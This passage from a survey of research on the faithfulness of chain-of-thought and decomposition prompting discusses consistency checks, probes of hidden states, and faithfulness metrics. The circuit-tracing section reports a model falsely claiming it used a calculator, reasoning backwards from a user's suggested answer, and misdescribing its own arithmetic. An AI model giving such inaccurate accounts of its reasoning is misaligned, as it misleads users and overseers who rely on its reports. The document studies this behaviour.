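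| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bamboogle | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The rule usually does better than asking the model about its own confidence, sometimes by a wide margin. Madhwal and colleagues emphasise another score, F1, on which the rule beat "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 comparisons. F1 is higher when a method catches more wrong answers and declines fewer right ones, but it is not very informative when the model is weak. Qwen3-8B got only 12.2% of the Bamboogle questions right when it answered directly, so declining every question would have given an F1 of about 0.94, slightly higher than the rule's 0.93.

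Another established method, self-consistency, asks the same question several times and checks how often the answers match. When the experimenters accepted any answer given in at least four of seven attempts, the method caught 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue, compared with 59% for the one-context rule. But that threshold was too lenient. When they scored answers by the number of matches instead, self-consistency did slightly better than the rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76 against 0.73, averaged over three datasets) and worse for the three other models tested. So for the strongest models, repeating a question may work about as well as decomposing it. The rule also needs a good plan for each question and uses 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.26 times for asking "Are you sure?".

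A disagreement rarely shows which answer to trust. When GPT-5.1's direct answer conflicted with the answer it reached through a plan in one context, both were wrong in 67.1% of the cases that Madhwal and colleagues classified. Only the plan's answer was right in 15.3%, and only the direct answer was right in 17.6%. For instance, when asked for the area of the largest city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² through the plan, but the expected answer was 310 km².

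The rule cannot catch an error that the model makes both when it answers the whole question and when it answers the parts. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, the one-context version caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one reason why agreement can mislead: models may consistently repeat a widely memorised misconception.

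### Agreement is not evidence of faithfulness

Agreement between prompts makes an answer more likely to be right, but it does not make the explanation more likely to be faithful. Suppose a user mentions liking the Alder ferry company, and the remark appears in both the direct prompt and the one-context prompt. If the remark sways the model both times, both answers will be Alder, but the written steps may not mention the remark.

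Even without a bias, agreement shows only that two procedures gave the same result. The direct answer might come from a memorised fact and the decomposed answer from a real comparison of the subanswers. Or the model might recall the same fact both times and write the subanswers without using them. If the direct answer involved no hidden reasoning, agreement also means that the model could answer without writing the steps. Models tend to rely least on written steps when they can answer without them, so the answers that look most trustworthy under this check may often come with steps that the model did not need.

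## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have to look at activity inside the network to find out whether a model goes through the steps that a decomposition would list, because two matching answers do not show how the model reached either one. They have found the intermediate result there for some two-hop questions, but for others the model seems to go straight to the answer.

### Reading and changing hidden states

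Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It can be decomposed into two questions, who performed "Imagine" (John Lennon) and who Lennon's spouse is (Yoko Ono). Lennon, whom the sentence doesn't name, is called the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. A model that writes only "Yoko Ono" may or may not have identified Lennon first.

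A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The model therefore can't identify Lennon before the end of "Imagine", and the answer has to come from the hidden states at the last word, "is".

Researchers have several ways to read a hidden state:

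- The logit lens treats a hidden state h from a middle layer as if it came from the last one, and converts it into a probability for every token: p = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h)). W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next token. If "John" ranks high, Lennon is readable at that point.
- Patchscopes copies the hidden state into a different prompt, which briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ends with a placeholder. The model continues from the copied state, and researchers check whether it writes about Lennon.
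- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the correct intermediate result, from the hidden state.

These methods show that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the answer changes.

### Looking for the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2 models of three sizes on 45,595 sentences like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They swapped in another singer's song, such as "Thriller", and used the logit lens to compare how strongly the two versions pointed to Stevie Wonder. At the best layer, the "Superstition" version pointed to him more strongly in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion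 one. Chance is 50%, because the test only compares the two versions and does not measure how often the model identified the singer.

To study the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the signal for Stevie Wonder:

h′ = h + α ∇_h recall(h)

Here α sets the size of the nudge, and recall(h) is the log probability of the first token of his name. They then checked whether the nudge moved the model's predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, where chance is again 50%. So larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. For the smallest model, both effects occurred in at most 46% of cases, where chance would be 25%.

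Results were much stronger for some types of question. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that for certain types the model used the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts. But their threshold for both hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and 12 of the 52 types passed it with the largest model.

Biran and colleagues took more care to exclude shortcuts. They dropped every question that the model still answered correctly when part of the prompt was missing, for example by producing "Yoko Ono" from "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". They then applied Patchscopes to six models, using between 172 and 656 correctly answered questions for each. The table covers four of these models, and its layer numbers are averages for correct answers.

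| Model | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Layer where bridge appears | Layer where answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 14.1 |

The bridge entity, Lennon, became readable at the song title, and the answer became readable some layers later at the last word, which is the order a written decomposition would follow. But the bridge entity was readable almost as often when the model got the whole question wrong, even though it could answer both parts separately, so identifying Lennon is evidently not enough to produce the right answer.

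Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies him too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his wife. They tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could process it through more layers. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. However, a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and success with any one of them counted. The result shows that extra layers can help, but it probably overstates how often lateness was the problem.

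### Models that seem to skip the middle step

In the study where they measured the compositionality gap, Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used only questions where the model had answered both the parts and the whole correctly, so missing knowledge could not explain any differences in how it worked.

One task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, for example going from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". The English opposite clearly became readable before the Spanish answer did. Another task was to give the birth year of a film's director, for example going from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942. Here the logit lens showed no sign of the director before the year appeared. Results differed even between very similar tasks. In one, the model added 10 to a number and doubled the result, and in another it added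 100 and doubled the result. The intermediate sum was readable in only one of the two.

Khandelwal and Pavlick scored the signal for the intermediate result from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the result ranked first in the whole vocabulary. The signal was usually either weak or strong, with 82% of cases scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Across tasks, its strength was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the model could do well with or without a strong signal.

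To test whether the model used the readable intermediate results, researchers took a hidden state from a run in which it was giving the German opposite of one word and inserted it into a run in which it was giving the Spanish opposite of another word. The original Spanish answer almost disappeared from the predictions and the Spanish opposite of the first word became more likely, so the model had been using the intermediate result. The same kind of swap generally had less effect on questions where no intermediate result was readable.

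The model was more likely to go straight to the answer on tasks where adding a single fixed vector to the input's representation brought it close to the answer's representation (r² = 0.65). Training may have effectively merged two steps into one for these tasks.

If this model wrote "Martin Scorsese" and then "1942", both subanswers would be correct, but they would not describe how it finds the year when nobody asks for steps. The model might still use the subanswers once it had written them. The director's name may also have been present in a form that the logit lens cannot read.

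### Final answers that appear early

The model's internal process may be less orderly than results on two-hop questions suggest. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. If the model resolved the hops in order, each intermediate result should become readable before the final answer. The table shows the average layer where each first became readable, for questions where the model answered both the full question and all its parts correctly.

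| Model | Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared in Llama before even the first bridge entity. GPT-J's averages do not show this, but they come from only 42 such questions. Liu and colleagues explain the early answers as a kind of intuition, in which the wording of the question triggers a likely answer before the model has worked through the facts.

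They also tested whether this early signal influences the answer. For token i and layer l, they replaced part of the network's activity with a version from a run on a corrupted question, and measured

effect = P(right answer, normal run) − P(right answer, after the replacement)

In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activity at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing it at the question's subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. The early answer was most striking in Llama, where activity at the last tokens had the least effect. That answer might be a by-product that Llama hardly uses, and the steps might still largely determine the answer it gives.

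### Knowing two facts without being able to combine them

Researchers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so a correct two-hop answer might just be memorised. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. They trained it on each fact individually, but on two-hop questions built from only some of the facts.

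The model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. It also improved when only the second fact had appeared in them. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the model trained.

The bridge entity became readable at layer 5. To test whether the model represented an entity the same way each time, Zhang and colleagues replaced its hidden state with one from a different fact involving the same entity. This usually made the answer wrong early in training but usually did not later, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the time of this change.

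Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to how the model's layers divide the work. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a new fact about the bridge entity, which they were never trained to do for facts seen only on their own. When the researchers made the model pass its hidden states through the same layers a second time, it could answer all the kinds of two-hop question.

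Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with ordinary sentences about 100,000 invented people. Their small models got up to 97% of single-fact questions right. They got only 1% to 2% right on questions that combined facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born, if the people had never appeared in combined statements during training. For people who had, accuracy on new questions reached 76%. Training texts that always named the friend did not, on their own, teach the models to answer without stating that intermediate step, and accuracy was 2%. Texts that left the friend unnamed raised accuracy to 54%.

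These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, but the results suggest why writing a subanswer can help. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input, so the lower layers can process it. This gives the model a second pass through its layers, much like the repeated layers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It also fits the earlier evidence that models use written steps when they could not otherwise combine the facts. In those cases, the model may have no hidden two-step process that the written steps could match.

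### Tracing individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced individual answers in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They mapped which features influenced which others for a given prompt, then tested the map by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

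In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step was real. But the map also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which means the model was using a shortcut at the same time. A written explanation that gave only the route through Texas would be correct but incomplete.

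They also examined three pieces of written reasoning about arithmetic:

- When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the map showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. It gave the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one.
- When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the map showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.
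- In another version of the cosine problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one.

The last case is the clearest internal evidence of biased reasoning. Hint experiments can show that a suggestion changed an answer, but here the researchers could see the model working backwards from the suggestion. Their method does not explain what determines which earlier text the model draws on, so they could not tell why the model gave weight to the suggestion.

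The evidence consists of only three written calculations from one model, one that matched the model's process and two that did not. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where they already had a good idea of what they would find, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, so the cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often written reasoning is faithful.

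### Where in a chain the steps stop mattering

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whole chains in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA) and tracking nested brackets, with 100 chains for each. They put an error into one step, deleted all the later steps, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell.

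That preference, LD, is the gap between the model's raw score for the right answer and its highest score for any other, divided by a constant S for each model. Their measure is

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If an error reduces the gap from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. A score of zero means the error made no difference, and a negative score means it made the right answer more likely. Ye and colleagues introduce S to make different models comparable, but S appears in every term of the fraction, so it cancels out.

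They use "reasoning horizon" to mean the step where an error does the most damage, and report that it comes 70% to 85% of the way through a chain. They conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm. The table gives the average NLDD, with the horizon in brackets.

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | 96.7 (step 6) | 96.1 (step 5) | 61.5 (step 6) |
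| Brackets | 12 | 3.0 (step 11) | 9.5 (step 11) | 12.5 (step 9) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 20.6 (step 16) | 84.3 (step 16) | −52.5 (step 11) |

Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70% and 85%. For two models, the last step in the logic puzzles was the most important, so there were no later steps for the model to ignore. The design also makes the decline hard to interpret, because an error in step 7 leaves the first six steps intact, and they may already be enough to answer the question. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this. A late error is also the last thing the model reads before answering, and Garcia's experiments showed how strongly small models can follow a chain's final line.

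Gemma's score of −52.5 on the logic puzzles is unusual because it got 99% of them right. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that its answers were fixed before it wrote the chain and that the chain was a distraction. But if the chain had had no effect on Gemma's answers, the score would have been close to zero. The chain clearly affected them, though not in the direction one would expect from sound reasoning.

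NLDD is calculated only from the model's output scores, although the paper's title refers to mechanistic evidence. The most useful internal result comes from the bracket task, where probes read the correct nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states 82% of the time, but Gemma got none of the answers right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had the information and failed to use it. A score of exactly zero could also mean that the software didn't recognise Gemma's answers. This explanation is more plausible because the paper reports an NLDD for this task, even though it restricts the measure to correct answers.

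### Causing an answer and describing a computation

A written subanswer can cause the final answer without describing how the model produced that subanswer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum at around 92 while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, in which it would add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

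Suppose the same sum is one step in a longer problem, where the model has to double the result. It writes 95 as a subanswer and then 190 as the final answer. If someone changed the 95 to 85, it would probably answer 170. The subanswer would pass any test of whether the final answer depends on it, but a sentence about carrying the 1 would still be false. Similarly, the invented cosine of 0.8 may well have led to the 4 that the model wrote next, but the model had worked backward from the 4 to get the 0.8.

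The internal evidence supports the causal claim better than the descriptive one. Changing an internal intermediate result, such as Texas, can change the answer, and models that cannot combine facts without writing them down probably rely on the written ones. It is much less certain that the text describes how a model obtains each result. Researchers have traced only a few cases, and some support this claim while others contradict it.

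Decomposition may reduce this problem because its explanations can contain fewer claims. A list that contains only "John Lennon" and "Yoko Ono" doesn't show how the model recalled the names, but it can be a fair record of what the final answer was based on. This doesn't help with one-word judgements such as "Yes", which still leave out the reasoning.

None of these studies tested factored decomposition. It should prevent the backwards reasoning in the cosine example, because the model would be asked for the cosine of 23,423 in a fresh context that contained neither the user's answer of 4 nor the instruction to multiply by 5. The model could still guess, and the explanation would still present the guess as a fact. Circuit tracing could show whether, at recomposition, the model gets "Yoko Ono" from the written "John Lennon", directly from "Imagine", or from both.

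## When accuracy and explanation quality are measured together

Factored decomposition did best on the 2023 tests of faithfulness, but it gave fewer correct answers than the other two reasoning prompts. Part of this apparent trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness may be real, but several measures of faithfulness also depend on how accurate a model is or how easily it changes its answers, so they can show a trade-off where none exists.

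### Accuracy on the four benchmarks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when Radhakrishnan and colleagues neither planted a bias nor altered any steps.

| Benchmark | Answer only, no examples | Answer only, with examples | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
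| OpenBookQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider direct answers with examples the fairest baseline, because all the reasoning prompts included examples too. Factored decomposition beat this baseline by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.0 on StrategyQA, two datasets whose questions usually need several facts. It gained only 0.6 points on TruthfulQA and lost 2.3 on OpenBookQA, whose elementary science questions often depend on a single fact and so leave little to decompose.

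With 300 questions per benchmark, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three to six points, so CoT decomposition's one-point lead on StrategyQA is weak evidence of a real difference. The margin for the averages is about two points, so the 4.2-point gap between CoT and factored decomposition is probably real, but the 0.4-point gap between CoT and CoT decomposition could easily be due to chance.

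### One score from three tests

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also plotted accuracy against a combined faithfulness score. They describe the three reasoning prompts as a Pareto frontier, which means that none of them is beaten on both measures by another. A footnote explains that they converted the truncation, corruption and bias results to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them, but it does not give a formula. One common method is

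rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The next table applies this formula to the published averages for the three prompts. It shows how such a score behaves, but its values may not match those in the original chart.

| Measure | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Corruption | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
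| Bias | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all three | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Average without corruption | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Factored decomposition scores 1.00 because it did best on every test, which does not mean its explanations are fully faithful. Adding a better prompt to the comparison would lower factored decomposition's score even if its explanations stayed the same.

CoT decomposition is slightly less accurate than CoT, and its higher faithfulness score depends entirely on the corruption test. Without that test, it would score lower than CoT on faithfulness too, so it would no longer be on the frontier.

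The choice of scale also matters. If we divide the truncation and corruption results by 100 and score bias as 1 minus the share of accuracy lost, the averages become 0.36 for CoT, 0.41 for CoT decomposition and 0.50 for factored decomposition. The order is the same, but factored decomposition's lead over CoT shrinks from 0.87 to 0.14. Its 4.2-point loss in accuracy looks much more worthwhile for a lead of 0.87 than for one of 0.14. The bias result is itself a change in accuracy, so the two axes of the chart are not entirely separate.

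### Five prompting methods on one model

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared plain CoT with four other methods on Llama 2, using a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model:

- **Self-consistency:** the model writes ten chains, and the most common answer wins. The explanation is the most probable chain that led to that answer.
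- **SEA-CoT:** this is the researchers' own method. It also takes a vote, but picks the chain that best fits the question and the winning answer. The model rates how well they fit, and software counts the words they share.
- **Question decomposition:** the model writes all its subquestions, then all the subanswers, and then a sentence that links them to a choice.
- **Self-Refine:** the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own response.

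The study tested decomposition in a single context, so it provides no evidence about factored decomposition. The study's linking sentence also supplies the last step that the 2023 decompositions often left out.

The questions came from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and QASC, whose multi-hop questions have eight choices each. Yeo and colleagues ran four tests on the explanations. In the paraphrase test, GPT-3.5 reworded the explanation, and the answer should stay the same. In the mistakes test, GPT-3.5 added an error to the explanation, and the answer should change. For decomposition, GPT-3.5 added the error by changing one subanswer.

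For the counterfactual test, GPT-4 edited each question so that another choice became correct. One question asked what best demonstrates "force causing an increase in speed", and the answer was a full bag swung in circles. GPT-4 changed this to friction causing a decrease in speed, which made skating on a rough surface correct. If Llama gave the new correct answer but its explanation contained none of the edited words, the explanation counted as unfaithful. For decomposition, the researchers checked only the subanswers. Subquestions that just copy the question therefore earn no credit, but this rule also penalises a model that mentions friction only in a subquestion and answers "yes".

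The last test measured how much the explanations helped a much smaller student model, with 220 million parameters, to answer the questions. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, and researchers often measure how much an explanation improves it. A simple before-and-after comparison has a flaw, because an explanation that ends with "so the answer is B" helps the observer without explaining anything. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) deals with this by sorting explanations according to whether the student can guess the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation leaks the answer. For each group,

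gain = (share right with question and explanation) − (share right with question alone)

LAS = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 80 explanations leak the answer and 20 do not. The student's accuracy rises from 55% to 95% in the first group and from 45% to 55% in the second. The overall gain is 34 points, but LAS is only 25 because it weights the two groups equally. Yeo and colleagues describe their version as measuring improvement in task performance, so they seem to have scored the student against the correct answers rather than Llama's. In that case, a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would lower the score.

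SEA-CoT had the highest average across the four tests, ahead of question decomposition and the other methods. The paper's StrategyQA results show how far this average reflects faithfulness. In all three rows below, the model chose its answer by the same kind of vote, and only the method of picking an explanation differed.

| Explanation chosen | Answers changed by rewording | Unfaithful in the counterfactual test | Answers changed by a mistake | LAS |
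|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.1% | 6.4% | 62.2% | 11.9 |
| By highest probability | 1.8% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 12.6 |
| By SEA-CoT | 1.2% | 3.8% | 61.2% | 17.0 |

Choosing a different explanation improved three of the four results without requiring a more accurate answer. But SEA-CoT favours explanations that share words with the question, and the counterfactual test checks for words from the edited question, so part of the improvement comes from the overlap between the selection method and the test. In the mistakes test, which is the most similar to the 2023 corruption test, SEA-CoT did no better than a random choice.

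### When weak methods score well

Self-Refine had low accuracy but scored well on the mistakes test. Yeo and colleagues attribute the high score to how easily its answers change. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and another gives it 95%. A false step that lowers both by 10 points changes only the first model's answer to "no", so the test counts only that model as relying on its explanation, even though the step affected both probabilities equally.

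A similar pattern appeared when Yeo and colleagues compared model sizes. With SEA-CoT on StrategyQA, a mistake changed 70.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and 61.2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. Harmless rewording changed 3.8% of the smaller model's answers and 1.2% of the larger model's. Subtracting these baselines reduces the gap from 9.4 points to 6.8, so general instability explains some of it but probably not all. The true baselines may be higher, because the researchers screened out rewordings that seemed likely to change the answer.

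The same correction would help with the decomposition results. In the 2023 corruption test, the model wrote new steps after each planted mistake, and its sampling was partly random, so some answers could have changed even without the mistake. Experimenters could measure how often this happens by having the model continue from the same point with the original step intact.

### Whether people can tell when an answer is wrong

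Subanswers may be useful to people even if the model did not use them. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, tested this with a small system that answered HotpotQA questions from supplied paragraphs. They asked the system each whole question and, separately, two subquestions written by another model. The system got 85% of the subquestions right when its main answer was right, and 64% when it was wrong.

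Fifty people then judged whether the system's main answers were right. Half of the 100 answers were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.2% |
| Question, answer and subquestions | 56.6% |
| Question, answer, subquestions and subanswers | 63.5% |
| Question, subquestions and subanswers, but no main answer | 53.1% |

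Showing people the subquestions alone did not help, but adding the subanswers did. Most of their remaining errors came from trusting the system too much. The reported figures imply that people recognised about 33% of the wrong answers when they saw only the question and answer, and about 45% when they also saw the subquestions and subanswers.

The quality of the subquestions mattered. In a second study, Xie and colleagues tested subquestions from three automatic systems on 30 new participants, using 60 of the questions. People judged 58.3%, 57.7% and 53.1% of the answers correctly, at best about the same as the 58.2% for people who saw no subquestions in the first study. People who saw better subquestions in the first study scored 63.5%, but that study used different people and a larger set of questions.

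The worst result came from a system called ONUS. Given a question about the French name for the war in which the Prussians occupied a certain building, ONUS first generated a question about the French name for "the war" and only then one about which war it was. Yet people preferred its explanations to those from DecompRC, the system with the 57.7% result. People most often ranked DecompRC's explanations last for how well-formed, relevant and informative they were, although they helped people more than ONUS's did. People's preferences were therefore a poor guide to which system's explanations were more useful.

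This study measured whether people can spot wrong answers, not whether the subanswers explain them. The system answered the main question without its subanswers as input, so they could not have influenced that answer. They work more like the consistency checks in the experiments that compare a model's answers to a question and to its parts. People may also have relied on their own knowledge. Someone who knows that a subanswer is false has good reason to doubt the main answer, however the system reached it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) identifies this as a general problem with asking people to predict what a model will do. It also cites earlier research that found no correlation between how convincing explanations were and how well they helped people predict a model's behaviour.

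### Predicting answers to similar questions

A newer measure asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will say about a different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call it normalized simulatability gain (NSG). In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the details of a similar patient. It predicts what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

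NSG = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

where a is the share of correct predictions. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, and NSG is 30%. A score of zero means that the explanation did not help, and a negative score means that it misled the predictor.

The two cases come from real datasets and differ in at most two features. This avoids damaged reasoning, which can look strange to a model, and planted hints, which newer models may ignore. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The explanations helped for every model, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests a model's explanation contains some information that an outsider could not work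 out from the question and answer.

But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women swapped places.

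NSG has its own problem with unstable answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, nobody can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good the explanation is. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues therefore sampled each model's answers ten times and calculated the best score any predictor could reach (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). For example, if a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time and predictors are already right 80% of the time without the explanation, NSG cannot exceed 50%.

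After three reasoning models were trained to write shorter chains, their NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The changes in NSG followed the consistency of the answers (correlation 0.87) much more closely than the length of the chains (0.46), so the drops don't necessarily mean that the models left out important reasons. One model's chains became 65% shorter while its NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

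A diabetes task shows how this happens. Before the training, the Olmo3-7B model answered "yes" for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and its chains named glucose as the main factor. After one form of training, it answered "yes" about half the time for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of the time for those with normal levels. NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, although the chains still named glucose. The explanations were less faithful in the sense that the model no longer followed the rule reliably, but rewriting them could not have made the answers predictable.

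The averages also obscure what happened when the model's answer differed between the two patients. In those cases, its chain made predictions 2 to 3 points worse, even before the training, whereas a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. These explanations mainly helped predictors recognise when the answer would stay the same, so they were of little use to someone who wanted to know what would change it.

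### Measures that follow accuracy

Bentham and colleagues found that their corrected measure of how often written reasoning changes a model's answer closely tracks accuracy, but they reject the conclusion that a more accurate model must give less faithful explanations. They suggest that a capable model may store the information in its written steps in its weights, and use it even when it isn't asked to write the steps. To test this, researchers could locate the stored facts that correspond to each step, alter them, and check whether the answer changes more than it does after random alterations. If it did, the steps might describe the model's reasoning well even though the model didn't need to write them down.

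Human judgements of faithfulness can show the opposite pattern. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed 1,303 explanations that four models had written and people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. People called 45% of the explanations for wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those for right answers. Answer correctness alone identified unfaithful explanations with an AUROC of 0.70, where chance is 0.5. None of the automatic measures built for this purpose did better, but a language model that read the question and the explanation reached 0.78.

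A measure based on removing steps scored 0.35, significantly worse than chance. Its average was lowest, 0.23, for explanations that people considered faithful and that led to right answers, compared with 0.41 for those they considered after-the-fact justifications of right answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a justification built around an answer may fail without it.

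This seriously challenges treating sensitivity to the steps as faithfulness, but the labels are also imperfect. People who read an explanation cannot see the computation behind it, and a wrong answer may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning. The language model may have done well partly because it judged the text in the same way. Still, the two studies show that whether accuracy appears to trade off against faithfulness can depend on how faithfulness is measured. More accurate models looked less faithful when researchers counted changed answers, but people labeling explanations rated them as more faithful when the answer was right.

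### Accuracy gains from voting

Voting, which takes the most common answer from several reasoning chains, can raise accuracy without changing how a model writes each explanation. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested this method with four models on 100 GSM8K mathematics problems, using 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem. Mehta counted a chain as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning, so the score measures only how often reasoning changed the answer. The table gives accuracy, followed by this score.

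| Model | 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 0.54 | 90%, 0.51 | 86%, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 0.27 | 74.3%, 0.89 | 74.3%, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 0.44 | 99%, 0.48 | 98%, 0.54 |
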